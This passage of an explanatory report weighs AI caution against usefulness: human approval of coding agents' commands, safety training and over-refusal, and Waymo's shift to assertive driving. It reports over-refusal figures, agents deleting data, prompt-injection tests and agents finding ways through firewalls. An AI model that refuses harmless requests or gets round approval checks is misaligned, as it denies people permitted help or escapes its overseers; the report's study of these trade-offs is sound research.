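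A pedestrian who calculated correctly would not step out in the mixed traffic, where the expected loss is about 110 seconds. If she could tell the cars apart, she would step out only in front of the self-driving ones. The danger comes from habit and from mistaking one kind of car for the other.

The 13 extra people who step out delay the car by 130 seconds in total, but they also save 260 seconds between them. If the car carries one passenger, the pedestrians and passenger together save time, although a taxi company that counts only its own trips would record a loss of efficiency.

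Millard-Ball expects cyclists to ride in the middle of the lane for the same reason. He also expects self-driving cars to cut in front of one another, because the other car will brake. According to UC Santa Cruz, where he worked, he thinks this disadvantage in city traffic may slow adoption of the cars. City planners could restore the cars' speed with fences, fewer crossings and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or accept slower cars and redesign the streets for walking. Only road data can show how many people act on the incentives the game describes.

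### People approving an agent's commands

Coding agents write software and run commands on their users' computers. Many ask for permission before they act, on the assumption that the user will stop anything dangerous. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic check the default for its coding agent, Claude Code, on most subscription plans. The check lets safe commands run and blocks risky ones without asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the data behind the decision.

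Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%.

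Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of the planted commands. After 50 or more prompts they stopped about 5%, while the check's rate stayed the same. This decline in attention among people who have to approve many actions in a row is called approval fatigue. Fatigue cannot explain all the misses, because testers missed five dangerous commands in six even at the start. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach the planted command late, part of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

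The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers stopped only 6 that the check let through. Adding review by people as inattentive as these testers would therefore have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. If people and the check had failed independently, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed, rather than 6, so those commands were probably also harder for people to recognise.

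In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure is weak evidence on its own, since most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off.

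A safeguard that people switch off protects nobody. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (Some reports involved both problems.)

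Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity rating of 7 meant harm such as deleting records from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automatic check.

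The check also appears to save time. Among customers on team and enterprise plans, its users proposed about 25% more code changes. If this result and the safety results hold up, manual approval fell well short of the best achievable trade-off between safety and efficiency. But people chose whether to adopt the check, and the most productive programmers may have been the most likely to adopt it.

### How far Anthropic's results reach

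The testers had no work of their own to lose. A programmer whose own project is at risk might read more carefully, although knowing that somebody was evaluating them should also have made the testers more careful. 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often programmers stop dangerous commands in their own projects, but the difference in setting is less likely to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

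The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100% and made the agent useless. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included at least one blocked action, but a full comparison would need the share of safe commands that people and the check each stop.

The flagged sessions are weaker evidence than the experiment, because both percentages depend on what the safety systems flagged. Suppose each way of working produces 10 serious harms in 10,000 sessions. If the systems flag 159 of the manually approved sessions and 417 of the automatically checked ones, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% and 2.4% of the flagged sessions are harmful, although the risk is identical. The published percentages don't rule this out. Users also chose between manual approval and automatic checks, and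 they may have chosen differently for risky projects.

Anthropic sells the product, so outside tests matter. It commissioned one from a firm called Trajectory Labs, which hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded with the check switched on, but on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the check had little to prevent. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it and wants more independent confirmation of the results on hidden instructions.

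### How much freedom users give their agents

An independent survey supports the idea that people often approve agents' actions carelessly. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing the finished code would not show, for example, that an agent had opened a file of passwords while working.

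Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavier users may hear of more problems and also approve more actions, but the association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more careless approval than the other developers for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

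Developers differed widely in how much freedom they gave their agents. On a five-point scale, 53% chose one of the two highest levels for testing and 34% did so for planning. But differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, while differences between activities accounted for only 2.1%. Developers who granted more freedom generally scrutinised the approval requests they still received less closely, and they did not use more safeguards to compensate. An agent's safety record with one group of users is therefore a poor guide to its safety with another. These figures come from volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, and a direct count of their approvals might give different results.

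People may also shift from approving each step to watching for trouble as they gain experience. Anthropic's records of Claude Code use, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), show that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users but also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Watching for trouble is a sensible use of limited time when mistakes develop slowly, but it cannot help with a command that deletes a database in a second.

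Developers should be cautious about treating approval clicks as a record of what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline. An agent that learned a user's preferences from such clicks would learn that she is happy with almost anything. Just as an obedient robot is limited by the quality of its orders, an agent that relies on her approval is limited by how well her clicks reflect what she wants.

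### Whether fewer questions restore attention

If a human reviewer's attention is limited, a system that refers fewer actions to her may lead her to stop more of the dangerous ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that refers five actions a day with one that refers five hundred. The second guard's routine requests leave the reviewer less attention for a dangerous action, though most people would call that guard safer. Suppose she can examine 20 requests a day properly and approves the rest unread. If the first guard refers 80% of dangerous actions, she stops 80% of them. With the second guard she stops only 4%, even if it refers every dangerous action, because she examines only 20 of its 500 requests.

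Sending the programmer fewer requests also gives her more reason to read each one. In the earlier example, she had to read for 53 hours to catch one dangerous command. If a filter removed 99% of the requests but none of the dangerous ones, she would need about half an hour.

The best independent test so far had discouraging results. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assistant's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, an automatic reviewer allowed eight of the necessary actions and asked the participant about the other ten. People in the third group first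 wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| Who decides | Questions per person | Excessive actions approved when asked | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| User decides on every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| Automatic reviewer asks about some | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The automatic reviewer raised the share of questions about excessive actions from 39% to 70%, but people did not become any better at refusing, as the difference between 40% and 46% could be chance. Those who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan cannot tell why, and the comparison is imperfect because this group was asked only about actions that their rules had not already settled. People in all three groups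 reported a high degree of control.

That mismatch is a reason to measure oversight by its results, since supervisors protect people only when they find and fix defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an eye-tracking study of people supervising a coding agent, distinguishes how careful they feel, what they do to look for evidence, and whether they find and fix a planted defect.

Eighteen questions in about two minutes is a weak test of recovery from fatigue, since nobody had time to become as tired as a programmer who answers hundreds a day. The simulation also involved no real money, and people might welcome some of the excessive actions. For example, 88% of the people who decided on every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The experiment shows that asking fewer questions is not enough by itself, but it doesn't show whether people would notice a plainly dangerous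 request if they rarely saw any requests.

People intervene more often when they expect danger. In a browser game described in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026), players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were dangerous, and the average player caught 66.3% of those, nearly five times the share that Anthropic's testers caught. The two groups saw different commands, though, and the players knew what they were looking for. While 35.2% of players caught every dangerous command, only 20.8% did so without blocking more than a fifth of the safe ones.

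A company cannot simply copy the game by making its agent misbehave more often. Bainbridge warned that if designers raise a system's failure rate to keep its operators alert, the operators stop trusting it. She cited an experiment in which people with a computer aid did worse than people without one, because they still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

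Asking users to approve a plan may work better than asking them to approve single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that prompts for single commands, the most common kind, give users the least information, while a plan shows what the agent is trying to do. But a user may reject a plan because she wanted a different design, not because she saw a danger, so the 39% figure is better evidence about alignment than about safety. An agent may also depart from an approved plan, yet Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

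The timing of questions also matters. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. When the system timed its questions by estimating how much time a check would save, people finished 13.54% sooner than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. Well-timed questions can save time because people can fix an early error before it spoils all the later steps. The experiment didn't measure harm, and the best moments for saving time may not be the best for catching dangerous mistakes.

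Some oversight happens before the agent starts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits in advance and planned with their agents, and they also watched the agents work and reviewed the results. Limits set in advance depend least on people's attention, as long as the system enforces them. Willison is struck by how well the strongest models find ways through firewalls, and he is looking for a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

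## Does making an assistant safer still make it less useful?

A permission system can stop an agent from deleting records, but an assistant that only answers questions does harm through what it writes. Developers reduce that harm mainly by training, which can make the assistant less useful in two ways. The assistant may get worse at tasks unrelated to safety, such as algebra, which is what "alignment tax" usually means. It may also refuse requests it could have answered safely, which is called over-refusal. People who think the trade-off between safety and usefulness is fixed expect any gain in safety to cause one or the other. Their opponents blame poor training methods and expect the loss to disappear as methods improve.

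### InstructGPT and the helpful, harmless assistant

OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3, a model that had learned only to continue text, to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that this made the model somewhat less accurate at answering questions about a given passage, choosing sensible endings to a text and translating from French. The researchers called this loss an alignment tax. They greatly reduced it by mixing in updates during reinforcement learning that made the model more likely to produce ordinary text of the kind GPT-3 had learned from. Raters liked the replies as much as those from the model trained without these updates.

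Customers would have noticed little of the remaining loss in performance. Questions about a supplied passage made up only 2.6% of a sample of their requests, and raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), whereas InstructGPT's preference training did not aim to make it harmless. Paid workers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. To gather helpfulness data, they picked the better reply. To gather harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. A scoring model trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, so training an assistant on helpfulness scores alone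 would push it towards dangerous replies. Scoring models trained on both kinds did well on both, and larger ones did better.

The tax depended on the size of the model. Small models did worse on a wide range of tests after the training, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got better at answering questions without worked examples and did about as well as before when given a few. Bai and colleagues warn that results from small models may not hold for large ones. Their warning also applies to much of the later research on the tax, which used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

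Because the workers steered conversations towards worse replies, the harmlessness data contained many examples of what to avoid but few of how to handle a dangerous question well. A model can score well on such data by declining anything that looks risky, including a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, a 2026 paper, still finds a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness in scoring models that learn both goals together. But it also finds that models trained on harmlessness are better than those trained on helpfulness at detecting replies that look helpful but are misleading or imprecise. Some of what safety training teaches is therefore useful in its own right.

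### The tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how safety training affects a model that has already been trained to reason this way. The researchers trained s1.1-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. One set of responses had a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. The other, from a collection called SafeChain, had long chains of thought. They then tested the model on 1,000 new harmful questions and three tests of mathematics and science.

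| Version | Harmful answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| With SafeChain examples added | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| With short refusals added | 0.8% | 32.5% |

None of the four versions is both safer and more accurate than another. The short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but they also reduced accuracy to below its level before the model learned to reason. With SafeChain, accuracy fell by 0.24 points for each percentage point of harmful answers removed. From there to the level of the short refusals, it fell by 0.79 points for each further percentage point removed.

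Other results in the same paper suggest that this pattern reflects poor technique rather than an unavoidable trade-off. On LIMO32B, a similar model, training on the SafeChain examples lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 49.5% to 41.4% and slightly raised the rate of harmful answers, from 29.5% to 30.5%, so the model became less useful without becoming safer. The short refusals also trained models both to decline harmful questions and to reason briefly, and only the first has anything to do with safety.

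Some of the apparent gain in safety may also be over-refusal. Huang and colleagues give a request for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word as an example of a harmful question. Many parents wouldn't want an assistant to answer that for their children, but a translator would find a refusal absurd.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss to safety examples written by another model or a person, which teach an unfamiliar way of reasoning along with the refusal. The proposed remedy has the model rewrite each example in its own words before training on it, and keeps the original where the rewriting goes wrong. On a smaller version of s1.1, training on the short refusals cut average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. With rewriting, accuracy was 48.7%, recovering about three quarters of the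 loss, while the average safety score fell from 99.5% to 96.3%. On another set of examples, rewriting doubled accuracy from 21.1% to 42.3% and left the safety score unchanged.

In the same study, ten examples were enough to teach effective refusals. If this holds more widely, developers who train on a thousand examples may be damaging the model long after it has learned to refuse effectively.

### Updates that avoid other abilities

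Training changes a model by small steps. For each step, the computer works out a gradient, a list showing how fast the error would rise if each parameter rose, and moves the parameters the opposite way. A step that reduces the safety error can increase the error on general questions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, remove the part of each safety step that would affect general abilities. They compute gradients on small sets of general examples, turn these into perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each of length 1, and replace the safety gradient g with

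g′ = g − Σⱼ ⟨g, uⱼ⟩uⱼ,

where ⟨g, uⱼ⟩ measures how far g points along uⱼ.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the safety gradient is (2, −1) and the gradient for general questions is (−0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is −2, so the corrected gradient is (0.8, 0.6). With a step size of 0.01, the ordinary step lowers the safety error by about 0.05 and raises the general error by about 0.02. The corrected step leaves the general error unchanged but lowers the safety error by only about 0.01, though more steps may make up the difference.

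The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, after two stages of safety training.

| Test | Before safety training | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to harmful requests | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Following detailed instructions | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Short factual questions | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 34.2 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
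| General knowledge | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Robustness to altered wording | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |

Projection almost eliminated the drop in performance on instructions and short factual questions, but general knowledge fell further than it did with ordinary training. The method protects only the abilities its reference examples cover, so a developer may leave others unprotected without noticing. In a separate test with a single stage of training, accuracy on short factual questions still fell from 3.3% to 1.9% when the references were all examples of helpful conversation. Adding examples about truthfulness prevented the drop. The guarantee also holds only for small training steps, and the protected directions shift as the model changes.

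*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts the change to a few words. It builds a "teacher" by adding a refusal signal to the model's internal activity, finds the 50 word fragments that this signal makes much more likely, and trains the original model to imitate the teacher on those fragments alone. With 100 harmful prompts, the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, and the average score on five ability tests rose from 68.9 to 69.2. On a smaller Llama model, the attack success rate fell from 5.3% to 4.1% and the average ability score fell from 63.6 to 62.9.

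These models were already fairly safe, so the method had much less safety to add than Huang and colleagues did, which makes a small loss in ability less surprising. The teacher also refuses harmless prompts, so over-refusal is the obvious thing to check, but none of the seven safety tests or five ability tests measures it.

### A tax that moved

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *SAVeR²* that their method effectively eliminates the tax. It rewards a reasoning model for assessing whether a request is malicious, keeping its thoughts and answer free of harmful content, making the two agree, and offering useful advice when it refuses. It also corrects the safety gradient only when the safety step would hurt reasoning, so it keeps any overlap that helps both.

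For a model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average ability score, which covers mathematics, coding and general knowledge, fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. For a model with 14 billion, safety rose from 65.8 to 94.3 and ability from 73.4 to 73.8. A single extra correct answer could account for that 0.4-point gain in ability, because one of the five ability tests has only 30 problems and each correct answer on it adds 0.67 points to the average.

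Sun, Liu and colleagues define the tax as a loss of reasoning ability, so it doesn't include refusals. They measured refusals separately, on harmless prompts that other researchers had written to look dangerous.

| Version | Harmless prompts refused | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 4.7% | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3 |
| STAR-1, another safety method | 35.0% | 94.3 |
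| SAVeR² without harmless examples | 47.7% | 99.0 |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples | 22.3% | 96.0 |

The version trained with harmless examples dominates STAR-1, so better training has improved the trade-off. It still refuses almost five times as many harmless prompts as the model did before safety training. The safety scores in the main comparison match those of the version trained without harmless examples, so that version was apparently the one that kept its reasoning ability. It refused nearly half of the harmless prompts, and its reasoning ability doesn't help users whose questions it refuses.

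### Safe completions

Refusal training teaches a model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how this goes wrong with a question about setting off a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way, gave full electrical specifications when the question read like a physics exercise, but refused a slightly more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

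OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5, judges the reply rather than the request. In the first stage of training, a reasoning model sees a prompt together with the written safety policy for its topic and picks one of three ways to respond:

- *Direct answer*: it answers in full when the request is harmless.
- *Safe completion*: it gives general guidance, without usable instructions, when the policy restricts the topic but does not forbid it.
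- *Refusal with redirection*: it declines when it cannot safely help even in part, briefly explains why and suggests something else.

Another model discards unsafe replies. The training prompt then omits the policy, so the model being trained has to learn to recall and apply it.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, each reply earns the reward

r = h × s.

The safety score s is 1 for a reply that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline case. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. A reply can be helpful directly, by doing the task, or indirectly, by serving the user's wellbeing and wider goals with a clear explanation or a safer alternative. Some invented scores for the firework question illustrate this.

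| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| General explanation with one risky detail | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Refusal of the specifics, with safety standards and a checklist for suppliers | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |

The last reply resembles what GPT-5 wrote. A reply with a safety score of zero gets no reward however helpful it is, so the product of the helpfulness and safety scores works like a limit for severe violations. A bare refusal gets little reward, so training favors replies that also say something useful.

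Between the extremes, multiplying helpfulness by safety lets a gain in one offset a loss in the other. A reply with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.8 would score 0.72 and beat the fully compliant one. Adding detail increases the reward whenever it raises helpfulness by a larger factor than it lowers safety. How strict safe-completion training is therefore depends on how severely the graders mark borderline replies. Safe RLHF instead limits average harm and adjusts a penalty to meet that limit.

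### What the controlled comparison found

GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of safe-completion training. Yuan and colleagues therefore also trained two versions of a smaller reasoning model, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. Both versions had the same architecture, data and amount of safety training.

Human reviewers compared safe-completion training with refusal training on prompts about illicit behaviour, drawn from a random sample of 2,000 prompts sent by ChatGPT users. Three to five people judged each pair of replies without knowing which model had written which. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies as safe, compared with 87% for refusal training, and the share of clearly unsafe replies was a third lower with safe-completion training. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained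 reply more helpful 30% of the time, with ties in the rest. When GPT-5 was compared with o3, reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's replies and 85% of o3's as safe. They found GPT-5's reply more helpful 56% of the time and o3's 32% of the time.

In an automatically graded test of about 9,000 prompts on a wider range of topics, the safe-completion version did worse than the refusal version in one area. It was slightly less safe on openly malicious prompts about illicit acts. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor, because the safe-completion version's unsafe replies were less severe overall. But a reply that tries to be of some use to a malicious person may include something they can misuse, which a bare refusal does not. A developer worried mostly about malicious users could reasonably prefer refusal training for their requests.

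The automatic helpfulness scores also need careful interpretation. The safe-completion version gained more than a full point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, but only a little for the harmless and ambiguous prompts that ordinary users send. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 and a reply with safety education 2, so a model that correctly refuses a malicious prompt can hardly score well. The human judgements don't depend on this scale, though reviewers can also like a reply for its tone.

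On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of them harmless, the two versions were equally safe, and the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. This is the best evidence that poor technique caused part of the old trade-off, because the versions differed only in the kind of safety training. The experiment had no version without safety training, so it cannot show whether safety training still reduced helpfulness.

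### What safeguards cost in use

Safety training is done only once, and it took little time in these experiments. Huang and colleagues needed about 10 minutes on eight processors for the short refusals and 15 for the SafeChain examples. Projection lengthened one stage of training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, but the older remedy, mixing in general data, took over four hours.

A safeguard that runs with every request adds expense and delay each time. SAVeR² trains a model to assess the safety of both harmless and harmful prompts before it starts on the task. If the assessment takes 60 word fragments and the rest of the reply takes 600, the model writes a tenth more text, and the user waits for the assessment first. A separate filter with a tenth of the assistant's parameters would add roughly a tenth to the computation if it read everything once. The delay can matter more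 than the added computation. If the filter must approve the whole reply before the user sees any of it, a reply that takes 20 seconds to write appears after 20 seconds instead of almost at once.

*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the assistant's internal activity as it writes, which avoids the need for a second model. When a request produces a pattern associated with refusal, the method pushes the reply first towards refusing and then towards explaining and suggesting alternatives. A quarter of the way to the maximum length, the push towards refusal has fallen to half its starting strength, and the push towards alternatives has risen by half. The method needs no retraining, but it must intervene at the right moments. Kwon and colleagues found that one earlier method of this kind intervened on many ordinary mathematics problems, while another missed many harmful prompts.

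The number of wrongly blocked requests is easy to underestimate because harmful requests are rare. Suppose an assistant receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others will stop 950 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones, so about five in six blocked requests are harmless.

The refusal rates for SAVeR² come from harmless prompts written to look dangerous, so they overstate what most users would see. If one harmless request in a hundred were like them, the version trained with harmless examples would wrongly refuse about 2,200 requests per million, compared with about 470 before safety training. Nurses asking about overdoses and novelists asking about poisons would be wrongly refused far more often than most users.

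The net overhead of running a safeguard also depends on what it replaces. Claude Code's automatic check appears to save time because it replaces constant requests for a person's approval. The same check would only add overhead to a chatbot that nobody was supervising.

These drawbacks affect safety as well, because a safeguard only helps if developers adopt it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt methods that are simple and do little damage to a model's abilities. Its method needs no new algorithm. It adds synthetic text to the data a model first learns from, and appears to affect general abilities only marginally.

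### Whether the tax can reach zero

There is strong evidence that some methods of making an assistant safer also make it less useful. Ouyang and colleagues found such a loss in 2022, and Huang and colleagues found a much larger one in reasoning models. What is lost depends on the method. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model in several ways and found that no method was best overall. Reinforcement learning against a learned score gave the best balance between brevity and offering alternatives, while training directly on people's comparisons gave more factually accurate answers to unfamiliar prompts.

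There is also strong evidence that better methods reduce the loss of ability caused by safety training. Mixing in ordinary text, rewriting the examples and projecting the gradient all recovered lost ability, and safe completions were more helpful than refusals and no less safe overall. A trade-off measured with one method therefore may not hold for others.

The evidence supports only in a narrow sense the claim that safety training can avoid making a model less useful. Some models have finished it with average scores as high as before, and Bai and colleagues' larger models improved. But an average can stay level while general knowledge falls, and a model can keep every ability while refusing more harmless requests, so researchers shouldn't assume that nothing was lost. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that they should measure safety, people's preferences and usefulness together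 instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

For some requests, no training method could remove the loss of usefulness. Suppose 100 people send the firework question in identical words, and 99 of them run licensed displays while one wants to build a bomb. The assistant cannot tell them apart from the request alone, so it has to treat them alike. Full specifications would help all 100, including the attacker. A general reply would hinder the attacker but send the 99 professionals elsewhere. A company could identify the professionals by checking licences, but this would take up their time and reduce their privacy.

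## Does more cautious driving make streets safer?

When a driverless taxi stops because it is unsure, it also holds up the people behind it, who didn't order the ride, whereas a chatbot's refusal mostly affects the person who asked. Robotaxis are probably the largest test so far of a learned policy among people who did not choose it. Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. In 2025 it made its cars less deferential, which was a chance to find out whether their caution had been protecting people or only delaying them.

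### From deferential to "confidently assertive"

Early Waymo cars gave way whenever they could. When a Waymo and a human driver reached a four-way stop at the same moment, the Waymo always let the other driver go first, the reporter Katherine Bindley says in WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). The cars also stopped when they were unsure what to do. One stopped in an intersection shortly before 9 a.m. and held up traffic until staff moved it, according to Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023).

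Some drivers took advantage of Waymos' caution. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* describes a woman who goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, because she knows they will stop. This is the same situation as the crossing game, with a driver instead of a pedestrian.

SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reports that by June of that year Waymo's cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, as most human drivers do, although this is technically against the rules. Bindley found that the cars had also become more likely to take their turn at a four-way stop, and that people had seen some of them changing lanes without signalling.

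Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, explained the change in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). He said the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" because passive cars disrupt traffic, and that it could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change. His example, which Wilkins repeats in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, is a delivery truck stopped in its lane on a road with a double yellow line. Drivers are not supposed to cross the line, but they are also not supposed to obstruct traffic. People carefully pass the truck, and Waymos now do the same.

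Waymo also thinks the new style is safer. David Margines, another product manager, argued that assertive drivers are more predictable because they do what others expect. That is plausible for someone driving behind a car, who gets little warning when it stops for no visible reason. SFist had not seen the data behind the claim.

Riders and pedestrians reacted differently. In a passage from the Journal's article reprinted by Human Progress, Jennifer Jeffries, who had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car, says she now happily takes Waymos downtown. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, was startled when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it. Another witness saw two of the cars weaving between lanes. Police in San Bruno pulled one over for an illegal U-turn but could not fine it, because California law did not yet let them ticket a car with no driver. Waymo told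 Bindley that it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road. These anecdotes cannot show how common such experiences were, but they suggest that the cars sometimes frightened people other than those whose time they saved.

### The crash record

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took the crash reports that US companies had to file from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents in which the automation was off. They then read the remaining reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. For example, they counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but not if a person complained of pain but left the scene.

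Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places and years would have had about 200 over that distance, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the results by city range from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. The rate in San Francisco was 35% lower. The true advantage is probably larger, because the human rate includes only reported crashes, and about half of all crashes go unreported.

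Waymo publishes its own figures, which run to June 2026 and cover Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The comparison group is everyone, including drunk and distracted drivers, who drives a passenger vehicle in the same counties on the kinds of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers upward because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The IIHS researchers found a reduction of 81% in the earlier period,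 so the company's figure is believable.

Part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars, which have nobody inside to hurt, rather than from safer driving. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined the federal crash reports of every company with automated cars and found that 52.1% of the driverless cars that crashed had no passenger. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. Empty cars can't explain the reduction in pedestrian injuries, though. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, while human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance.

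Waymo's cars crash much less than human drivers do, but this is weak evidence that cautious driving makes streets safer. Replacing human drivers also eliminates drunk driving, texting and falling asleep at the wheel, so the cars might crash less than people do even if they drove aggressively.

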